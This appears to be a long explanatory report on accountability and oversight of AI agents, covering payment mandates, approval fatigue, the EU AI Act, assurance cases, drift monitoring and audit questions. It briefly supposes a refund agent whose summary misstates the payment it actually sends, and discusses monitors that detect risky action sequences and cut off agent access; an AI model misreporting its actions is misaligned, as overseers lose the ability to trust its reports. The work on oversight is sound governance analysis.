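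Signed payment mandates put both forms of approval into practice. In the Agent Payments Protocol that Google launched in September 2025, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and lets the agent buy later. Merchants and payment companies can check the signature. If Instacart had demanded a cart mandate, Operator couldn't have completed the purchase without Fowler's signature. But an intent mandate for "a dozen eggs, up to $35 delivered" would have allowed it, even if Fowler had assumed the agent would look for a better price.

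The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in with Maria Lindqvist's account, the log will record its payments as hers. In February 2026 the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The center asked industry, among other things, how to link an agent's identity to that of the human who authorises its actions, and how to keep logs of those actions that nobody can secretly alter. The paper set no requirements, so a company can't yet claim to comply with it.

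### Too many requests, and summaries that mislead

Frequent requests for approval can make each approval less meaningful. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. But someone who has approved the last fifty requests with good reason is likely to pay less attention to the next one, an effect known as approval fatigue.

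One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining the agent to a sandbox, where it can reach only certain files and websites, cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. That figure is the company's own, and fewer requests help only if the sandbox confines the agent as intended. The retailer could do something similar with its scope approval. Supervisors signing 2,500 refunds a month would face about 120 every working day. If they signed only 200 large or unusual payments a month, they would face fewer than ten a day and could review them all in under two hours, at ten minutes each.

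Careful reviewers can still approve the wrong action if the summary they see doesn't match it. Suppose the agent's summary reads "Refund €84 to the customer's card", but its command sends €840 to a new account. If the supervisor's device signs the command, her signature will be valid and the payment software will pay.

This happened in February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, though no AI agent was involved. Several employees approved what looked like a routine transfer. Attackers had tampered with the software that displayed it, and the transaction the employees actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. They took about $1.5 billion. Every signature was genuine, and requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same false display.

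For this reason the agent shouldn't write the text that the supervisor approves. Ordinary software should build it from the same fields that go into the hash, with the payee, account and amount in plain view. EU payment rules require something similar, called dynamic linking, for many online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. For the largest refunds, the supervisor could also confirm the details on a second device. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend an independent channel for verifying high-risk actions. At Bybit, a readable display on a separate device could have exposed the attack.

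### Who takes the blame

Better records may also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. If a retailer sets a quota of 240 reviews a day and stores every signature, it can use those tamper-proof records to blame employees for the agent's errors.

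This is a serious objection, but it applies more to how organisations use records than to the records themselves. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey how various disciplines understand accountability, with the aim of designing software agents that can take part in it. In one account they describe, the responsible person explains what they did, and the other side asks questions and hears their defence before reaching a judgement, which may include a sanction. The defence can point to circumstances outside the person's control. An employer that disciplines a supervisor on the basis of a signature alone skips the questions and the defence, and so misses a chance to learn that the screen was wrong.

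It is fair to hold an approver responsible if they had time to examine the case, the information needed to judge it, and the power to refuse. Lawyers who cite invented cases usually have all three, because they can look up a case before the deadline and nobody can make them sign. An employee approving refunds has none of them if they get two minutes for each one, have no access to the bank's name check, and have a manager who complains about every rejection.

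In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Keckley (2026) reports on three lawyers responsible for a Delaware brief that contained AI-generated citations. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two. This seems about right, because the local counsel had too little time to check the brief, but a lawyer who can refuse to sign a brief he hasn't read should do so.

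The retailer can use its approval records to test whether its supervisors meet the three conditions. The times show how long supervisors spend on each case, and the saved screens show whether the decisive fact was displayed. Power to refuse is harder to establish. If supervisors have rejected nothing in a year, either the agent has made very few mistakes or they don't feel free to say no. The retailer could plant a few wrong payments to help find out which. It should also check how often managers overrule a rejection and what then happens to the supervisor who made it.

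Even under fair conditions, accountability can make supervisors too cautious. Cranefield and Oren cite earlier work which found that people become more cautious about taking risks when they expect to answer for their actions. A supervisor who fears blame for a wrong payment, but not for a wrong refusal, has a reason to refuse valid refunds, so the retailer should review both kinds of error in the same way. If the retailer has denied supervisors the time, information or power to do the job, the relevant signature is that of the manager who set the quota.

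## Standards, certification and monitoring after release

The head of payments who signs for the whole refund agent relies on evidence that other people produced. Customers, insurers and courts have to rely on the same evidence, and they may want someone outside the retailer to examine the agent.

### Who can vouch for a whole system

The developer knows most about an agent, including which tests it failed before release, but gains most from a favourable verdict. If the agent runs on another company's model, even the developer may not know how that company trained it. The retailer sees complaints and overrides once the agent is in use, but may know little about how it works.

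An outside auditor sees only what the contract allows. An auditor who has only documents can check that the company had a test plan and followed it. An auditor with a copy of the agent can run new requests, and one with the live logs can compare test results with what happened to customers. Anyone relying on an audit report should find out which of these the auditor had, and who chose and paid the auditor, since this is often the company being audited.

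Some products sold in the EU need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess whether products meet the requirements of a law or standard (conformity assessment). Under the EU AI Act, however, developers may assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, so many high-risk systems will be declared compliant without an independent check. Some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for that product.

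Regulators can demand documents and logs, but they often get involved only after a complaint or an incident. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with AI already covers the refund agent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the European Commission's AI Office enforces this duty if the same company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it, and national authorities enforce it for most other systems. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies to report the maker of a model they build on. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

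### A certified organisation and a certified product

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which it manages its use of AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has these and follows them. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. A retailer whose AI agent got 38% of gift-card orders wrong could still hold the certificate if it had assessed the problem, made someone responsible for it and recorded the decision.

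The certificate still has some value, since a retailer with no such process might never have discovered the 38%. But customers can easily mistake the certificate for a statement about the agent.

A certificate for the agent's performance would cover one version under one set of operating conditions, so a material change to either could invalidate it within weeks. Management certificates typically last three years, with yearly checks, so one issued in 2026 could still be valid in 2028, after the retailer had replaced the agent's model several times.

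### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. For the refund agent, the provider might be a software company and the deployer would be the retailer.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must also set metrics and probability thresholds, then test the system against them.

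Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. (The rule that two people must confirm a face match is a further requirement in the same article.)

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to errors and faults. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next.

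None of the three articles specifies an error rate. The provider sets its own thresholds under Article 9 and is the first to decide what accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15. A regulator can disagree, but perhaps only after the system has been in use for some time.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

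| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device, toy or lift | 2 August 2028 |

Refunds are not among the listed areas, so the retailer can use Articles 9, 14 and 15 as a model but doesn't have to follow them. An agent that decided loan applications would be covered. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer wouldn't remove a system's high-risk status because it wouldn't change the system's purpose. Splitting the loan agent into one system that scores applicants and another that acts on the scores wouldn't remove that status either, because regulators would assess the two together.

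### The first harmonised standard

Companies usually show that they meet EU product rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

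The Commission asked for standards on AI in May 2023. It announced the first listing of a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have such a system. The standard therefore concerns the provider's organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and gives no presumption that a product is accurate enough or that people can oversee it.

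Late standards and delays in setting up national authorities were among the reasons for the Omnibus. But the new dates are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear. If the standards on accuracy and oversight are late again, providers will have to interpret "appropriate" and "effectively" for themselves.

People outside the standards bodies also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness. Her request matters because the standards may settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as how to test human oversight.

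### Awareness of automation bias, but no catch rate

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so two providers could print the same warning even if one system's reviewers caught 30% of its errors and the other's caught 90%.

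The duty also falls on a company that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The software company designs the refund agent's review screen, but the retailer decides how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. That reading is plausible, but the text doesn't state it.

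Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told about the bias and use timestamps to assess whether they seemed to be paying attention.

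People may also disagree about what the reviewer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview, a ratio of 75%. The employer may still consider this fair, because the difference is one person. Evaluators can't count the approval as a missed error if nobody can say whether the reviewer should have objected. Refund decisions are easier to assess, because the order record and the policy settle most cases.

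Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. The most rigorous approach would be to test every oversight arrangement by experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers to find that too costly and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

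Such a clause would stay current but wouldn't specify how good a company's reviewers have to be. A minimum catch rate would, but a single figure for both border control and university admissions would be arbitrary, and any minimum would reward reviewers who reject everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on over-reliance already gives providers a reason to encourage too many rejections, which burden deployers and the people the decisions affect. A better standard would require companies to measure both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate, and let each sector set the limits. This needn't take long. Checking 100 planted errors a month at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, plus the time to write them.

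Under the Act, a provider can also conclude from its own assessment that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it only supports a completed human assessment. Article 14 then doesn't apply and nobody has to consider automation bias, although people may over-rely on such a system too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check the Act's safeguards against automation bias before they claim this exemption.

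Data protection law is stricter about nominal reviewers. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision could count as automated if it depended decisively on the automated score, even though a bank employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

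### The position in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and following it doesn't lead to certification. It has four functions: govern (who is accountable and who controls changes), map (where and how people will use the system), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (acting on the results). In 2026 NIST added a draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Pan and colleagues summarise its method as four stages: state the objectives, construct evaluations for the specific context, apply the measurements, and question the evidence. For the retailer, this would mean testing the agent on its own orders and then asking whether the results support the claim. Whoever uses the draft sets the pass mark.

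State legislators have focused more on outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal will depend on whether the auditor tests systems or only compares a company's conduct with its written policies.

Two California bills from 2025 covered AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them.

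The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it doesn't break the law.

### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. It includes the full reasoning behind that judgment, which certificates and audit reports often omit. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace the adoption of assurance cases in Britain's offshore oil industry to the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often use them when deciding whether to approve a system.

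The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into supporting claims, explains why those would establish the main one, and attaches evidence to each. With invented results, the main claim for the refund agent might be:

> The June version of the agent is acceptably safe and reliable for deciding refunds on orders under €300 that the customer paid for with a single card and wrote about in English.

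The argument is that the risk is acceptable if each serious failure is either rare enough or blocked by software, and if customers can get the remaining errors corrected.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 2,000 requests | 9,500 different requests, with one wrong payee | New model, instructions or payment software |
| The agent can't open other customers' orders | Engineers inspected the permissions; testers failed in 500 attempts to get round them | Any new tool or access right |
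| No type of order has an error rate above 2% | 1,500 requests of each type, with at most 20 errors in any | New returns policy; a new type of order |
| Reviewers catch at least half of the errors in flagged cases | They caught 60 of 100 planted errors | New screen, new team or higher quota |
| Customers who dispute a refusal reach a person within two working days | Three months of records; test calls by staff | A queue longer than two days |

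Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. For example, this table has no row for double payments, which the failure analysis listed, so the case is incomplete until someone adds one. The numbers are also reliable only if future requests resemble the tested ones.

The last column may be the most useful part. Pan and colleagues recommend writing such a case before giving a system more autonomy, and stating in it the limits of the evidence and what would require the team to refresh it. Agreeing on those conditions in advance makes it hard for a manager who wants to keep the agent running after a change to argue that the old tests still count.

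Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. They would ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object to the system, given how it distributes benefits and risks. The case above omits Polish-speaking customers because they are outside the envelope. An ethics case would have to include them and justify their longer wait. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method only with a hypothetical robo-taxi service, so their paper doesn't show how well the method would work in practice.

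A well-documented argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe, and the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. The retailer should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to try to disprove each claim.

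In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for training its most advanced models. These are difficult to check independently because the company that writes the argument also holds the evidence. An outsider who receives only the finished document can find faults in its logic, but would need access to the test records, and preferably to the model, to tell whether it leaves out a bad result.

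### Keeping the claim true after release

The retailer's evidence describes past performance, so the retailer has to keep checking that the claim still holds. It needs failure rates per unit of use, and the unit should match the type of failure. Suppose the agent makes 9,000 payments from 10,000 requests in one month and sends 45 to the wrong person. The next month it receives the same number of requests but refuses more of them, making 6,000 payments and sending 36 to the wrong person. Wrong payments have fallen from 0.45% to 0.36% of requests but risen from 0.5% to 0.6% of all payments. For disclosures of personal data, the better unit may be the number of orders the agent opens.

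Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes earlier results a poor guide to current performance. Either the requests or the agent can change, and different checks detect each kind of drift.

Software can detect changes in the requests by comparing each day's mix with the mix in the tests. Normally about 13 of the day's 333 orders involve a gift card, but in January about 53 do. That is far outside ordinary variation, so the retailer could spot the change within a day without knowing whether any decision was wrong.

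The retailer can detect changes in the agent by rerunning a fixed set of old requests every night. If the answers change, something in the system is different, perhaps because the company that makes the model has updated it without notice. This test can't detect a change in what customers ask for.

The retailer also needs to check current decisions directly. Suppose employees audit 50 random decisions a day, and the retailer investigates if they find four or more errors. At the normal error rate of 2%, this rule causes a false alarm about once every eight weeks. If the error rate jumps to 6.5%, as it did in January, the audits detect the change in two to three days on average. Raising the limit to five errors reduces false alarms to about one every ten months, but detection then takes four or five days, with about 15 extra errors on each of those days. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the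 method according to how serious false alarms and late detection would be. A team that has to investigate a false alarm every few days may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Some failures are visible only across several actions. One refund to a new bank account can be normal, but 40 refunds from different customers to the same account suggest fraud. Pan and colleagues want monitoring to detect such sequences before the money leaves and to respond according to their severity. The software might log a minor oddity, pause for human confirmation if the risk is greater, and cut off the agent's access in the worst cases. Pan and colleagues suggest judging this monitoring by the dangerous actions it misses, the false alarms it raises, how quickly the team detects and contains problems, and how many unsafe actions it stops before they take effect.

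### Reporting failures and checking the repair

Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to make sure a reported failure leads to a repair. For example, if an AI agent makes a double payment, an employee records what happened, how severe it was and which version of the agent was running. Engineers find the cause, change the software and retest it. They close the case only after comparing the failure rate before and after the repair.

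The last step is easy to rush. Suppose the agent made 12 double payments in 40,000 requests before the repair and two in the next 20,000. At the old rate, the retailer would have expected about six, but would see two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. The repair has probably helped, but the retailer needs to monitor the agent for longer to be sure. Forcing timeouts in a test would show much sooner whether the repair works.

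Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A misdirected €40 refund wouldn't normally qualify, so the retailer has to record smaller failures like this itself.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the controls they recommend are good engineering practice whose effect on reliability in the field has not been measured. Measuring it would require long-term records that link each failure to the system's version, settings and amount of use. A retailer that keeps such records can at least find out which controls work for its own agent.

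### Which changes need new tests

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard this can be to judge, using the example of a hospital triage system that is updated overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. The provider retrains the model, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians disagree.

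Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if three things do: its purpose, the commitments that define proper functioning, and how well it meets them. By this test, the fairness constraints and new explanations make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them. The test is useful because a system can't pass it on stable accuracy alone. But if the test were applied literally, a system that had only become more accurate would also count as new, and a provider might hesitate to release an improvement that required another costly assessment.

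The Act's transitional rule could similarly give companies a reason to leave old designs alone. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from reassessing every old product.

The retailer can match its tests to the change. A new returns policy requires tests of the decisions it affects, while new payment software requires tests of payees, double payments and timeouts. A new model can change any of the agent's behaviour, so it requires the full set of tests. Pan and colleagues would treat changes that a self-improving system makes to itself in the same way. Each change would get a version number and an independent test, and a person would have to confirm it if the consequences could be serious.

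Running a new version alongside the current one reduces the work of retesting. The new version decides a month's requests but cannot make payments, while the current version handles them as usual. Suppose the two disagree on 150 of 10,000 requests, and employees find that the new version is right in 95 cases, the current version in 40, and neither in 15. The new version therefore makes 55 fewer errors, and employees had to examine only 150 requests to establish this. They should still look closely at the 40 new mistakes, since one of them could be a disclosure of personal data. Some of the disagreements may also be random, because an inconsistent agent can decide the same request differently on different runs.

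After that, the retailer can give the new version a small share of live requests. At 5%, it would handle 500 a month, enough to expose a gross fault. But if it paid the wrong person in 1 of 2,000 requests, the retailer would have a 78% chance of seeing no such error in the first month, so a clean month doesn't replace the earlier tests.

The retailer also needs to be able to roll back the agent, which means restoring an earlier version. This works only if everything that version depends on is still available and its instructions are still correct. The model's maker may have withdrawn the old model, or the old instructions may contain last year's returns policy. If the agent stores notes between conversations, a false rule it saved last week could survive the rollback, so the retailer must be able to restore or delete those notes too. The retailer should practise rollback before it needs it,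 including finding and correcting the decisions the faulty version made.

### What a falling override rate means

Retailers may be tempted to monitor the agent by how often reviewers override it, because their software already records this. A fall looks like good news. But the number of overrides depends on the reviewers as well as the agent:

overrides = wrong decisions × catch rate + right decisions × false-rejection rate

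Suppose reviewers see all 10,000 decisions and the number of overrides falls by about a quarter. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | Before | Better agent | Less attentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| False-rejection rate | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Overrides | 218 | 159 | 158 |
| Errors let through | 80 | 40 | 130 |

The retailer's dashboard would look almost the same under either explanation, even though the number of errors that get through has halved under one and risen by more than 60% under the other. Managers who saw only the overrides might reduce the review team in both cases.

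The retailer can plant errors to tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become less attentive. Of 100 wrong decisions added to the month's work, reviewers will catch about 60 if the agent has improved and about 35 if they have become less attentive. That difference is too large to be chance. A drop from 60 to 55 could easily be luck, so the retailer should track small changes over several months. Airport security uses the same approach, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them.

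The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the agent made. If a second employee confirms that 70 of the 158 overrides were correct, and reviewers caught 35% of the planted errors, the agent made about 70 / 0.35 = 200 errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Random audits provide a separate check on the estimate.

The mix of planted errors has to change when the agent's mistakes change. If an update eliminated the agent's mistakes on single-card orders, only the gift-card errors would remain, and reviewers catch 31% of those. A retailer that kept planting the old mix would still measure a catch rate of about 43%.

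## Checking whether practice matches the stated principle

The retailer can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention. A business customer, journalist or regulator usually has much less information, perhaps one sentence on a website: "Our AI is reliable, and people check its decisions." They have to ask for documents to test that claim.

### Five questions and the documents that answer them

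The order of the questions matters because a failure rate is meaningless until someone defines failure, and a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there are. The table's answers for the refund agent are invented.

| Question | Document | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What counts as a failure? | Failure definition and operating envelope | "The agent gives accurate, helpful answers" | "A wrong payee, wrong amount, wrongful refusal or look at another customer's order, on single-card orders under €300 in English" |
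| 2. How often does it fail? | Test report with the sample size | "99% accurate in testing" | "One wrong payee in 9,500 different requests; June version" |
| 3. How many errors do reviewers catch? | Results of planted errors | "Experienced staff review every case" | "60 of 100 planted errors; they also rejected 11 of 1,000 correct decisions" |
| 4. Who approved this decision? | Approval record | "Our team signs off all large refunds" | The full record for a refund that the auditor picked |
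| 5. What has gone wrong in use? | Incident log with the amount of use | "Only three incidents this year" | "Nine wrong payees in 27,000 payments; customers reported six and our audits found three" |

The weak answers could all be true, but nobody could disprove them if they were false. The strong answers include unflattering numbers, such as the 40 planted errors that reviewers missed.

The auditor should look further into a perfect score. If reviewers caught 20 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86), and the errors may have been too easy to catch. The auditor should also check whether the version in the test report is the one now running.

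For the fourth question, the auditor should choose the records, because the organisation would probably choose its best ones. If 60 randomly chosen records are all complete, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the records are incomplete. Complete records don't prove that anyone examined the cases, which is why the third question comes first.

An empty incident log is weak evidence of reliability unless the organisation was looking for incidents. If every entry began with a customer complaint, the organisation isn't finding its own errors.

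An organisation can have good reasons for not publishing these documents. Approval records contain personal data, and a fraudster could exploit knowing which payments nobody reviews. The organisation can still show the documents to an auditor in confidence. If it hasn't measured something yet, saying so is better than giving any of the weak answers, because the buyer then knows what to ask for before signing.

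### What developers make public

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 widely used AI agents by the end of 2025. It covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

| What the researchers found in public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 for data security | 25 |
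| An AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card (safety report) for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

About 17% of the agents had published safety results, while 83% had a compliance standard. Developers evidently find it easier to document how they run their companies than how their products behave. The nine sets of benchmark results come closest to reliability figures, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how often an agent fails at a stated job.

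Agents for business workflows, the kind a retailer would probably buy, had the largest gaps. The researchers found no information on 66% of the safety items they looked for, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot's Breeze Agents had been through penetration testing, in which a security firm tries to break in, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Breeze also requires human approval of actions by default, although agents that start automatically can run without it. A company could therefore run Breeze without human approval and still truthfully say that the product has it.

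The index can't show how much testing developers do in private, and large customers may see more under contract. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures count agents, so developers with several agents are counted more than once.

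*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on 100 items of disclosure. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the items cover topics such as training data, computing power and use, so the average is weak evidence about reliability in particular.

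Changes in method may also explain part of the fall. The researchers rewrote the items, added companies, and gathered the information for six companies themselves instead of receiving a report. But all six companies for which they list a change from 2024 scored lower, by amounts ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, so some of the decline is probably real.

Their findings about test results are more useful here. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but usually with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If a model saw the questions in training, a high score may reflect memory, in which case the model would do worse on a retailer's own requests. A buyer who sees a promising published score should still test the model.

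### What practitioners and surveys report

The earliest evidence used here on how developers apply the principles is now dated. It comes from *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, which reports interviews held from February to April 2021 with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, and accountability in 13. The interviewers had shown everyone a summary of the Australian principles beforehand and asked which were most relevant to their work, so the counts partly reflect that prompting.

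The difficulties the researchers described are more informative than the counts. One asked, about a system that changes over time, "when do you have a complete assessment really?" Another had built a system to make recommendations using criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored the recommendations and decided using other criteria. A third said that cautions about the data tend to get lost once other people use the model, and that developers have little control over this. The researchers all worked at one public agency before ChatGPT existed, but a company that buys an AI agent to handle refunds today also separates the people who know the system's limits from the people who use it.

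A more recent study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in depth. Practitioners' biggest challenge in developing agents was reliability. Most teams had responded by keeping their agents simple, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In addition, 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These findings suggest that many practitioners take human checking seriously, but they don't show how many errors the checkers catch.

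Surveys of organisations are less reassuring. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less of it. McKinsey ran the survey in July 2024, so practice may have changed. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

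Neither survey defines a good review, so someone who glances at a draft and someone who checks every figure could both answer yes. Respondents in McKinsey's survey may also not know what happens in other departments. A low share isn't always bad, since not every suggested email subject line needs a person's approval. The surveys do show that an outsider can't assume a person has looked at an organisation's AI output, let alone checked it carefully.

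*Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources published between January 2020 and June 2025. It counted safety, reliability and hallucination as one theme, which appeared as a risk in 41 sources. Human oversight appeared in four.

The researchers say their counts measure how widely sources discuss a risk, not how often it occurs or how severe it is, so the counts don't show that hospitals neglect oversight. The counts also don't show that medicine worries about reliability ten times as much as about oversight, because the researchers counted sources that treated oversight as a risk, and many writers treat it as a remedy. The review describes human control as one of the main concerns of its 22 legal, policy and ethical sources. Only 12 of the 58 sources concerned agents in the strict sense.

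One of the review's case studies is better evidence of a gap between principle and practice. US hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, before it had enough independent testing. When Wong and colleagues tested it at Michigan Medicine in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model is old and wasn't an agent, but the case shows why the second question is about testing on the organisation's own cases.

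### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. A document released by the Department of Finance describes an independent assurance review, including a check of the system's computer code against legislation and policy. Deloitte was to deliver a statement of assurance and a final report.

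The final report went through clearance in early July 2025. According to emails DEWR released, the department planned to send its last feedback by the end of 2 July, and Deloitte was to review the edits on 3 July. The report is dated 4 July, and the department published it on its website that month.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports. A journalist then sent DEWR a list of suspect references, which the department has released. The list included a supposed 2021 book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford about Centrelink, the government's welfare agency. The statement of assurance, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, cited the same book as an example of the academic literature that Deloitte had reviewed. The final report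 also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October. DEWR (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Fortune (2025) reported that in the new version Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service for running OpenAI's models, and said the changes didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The department corrected the report again on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%.

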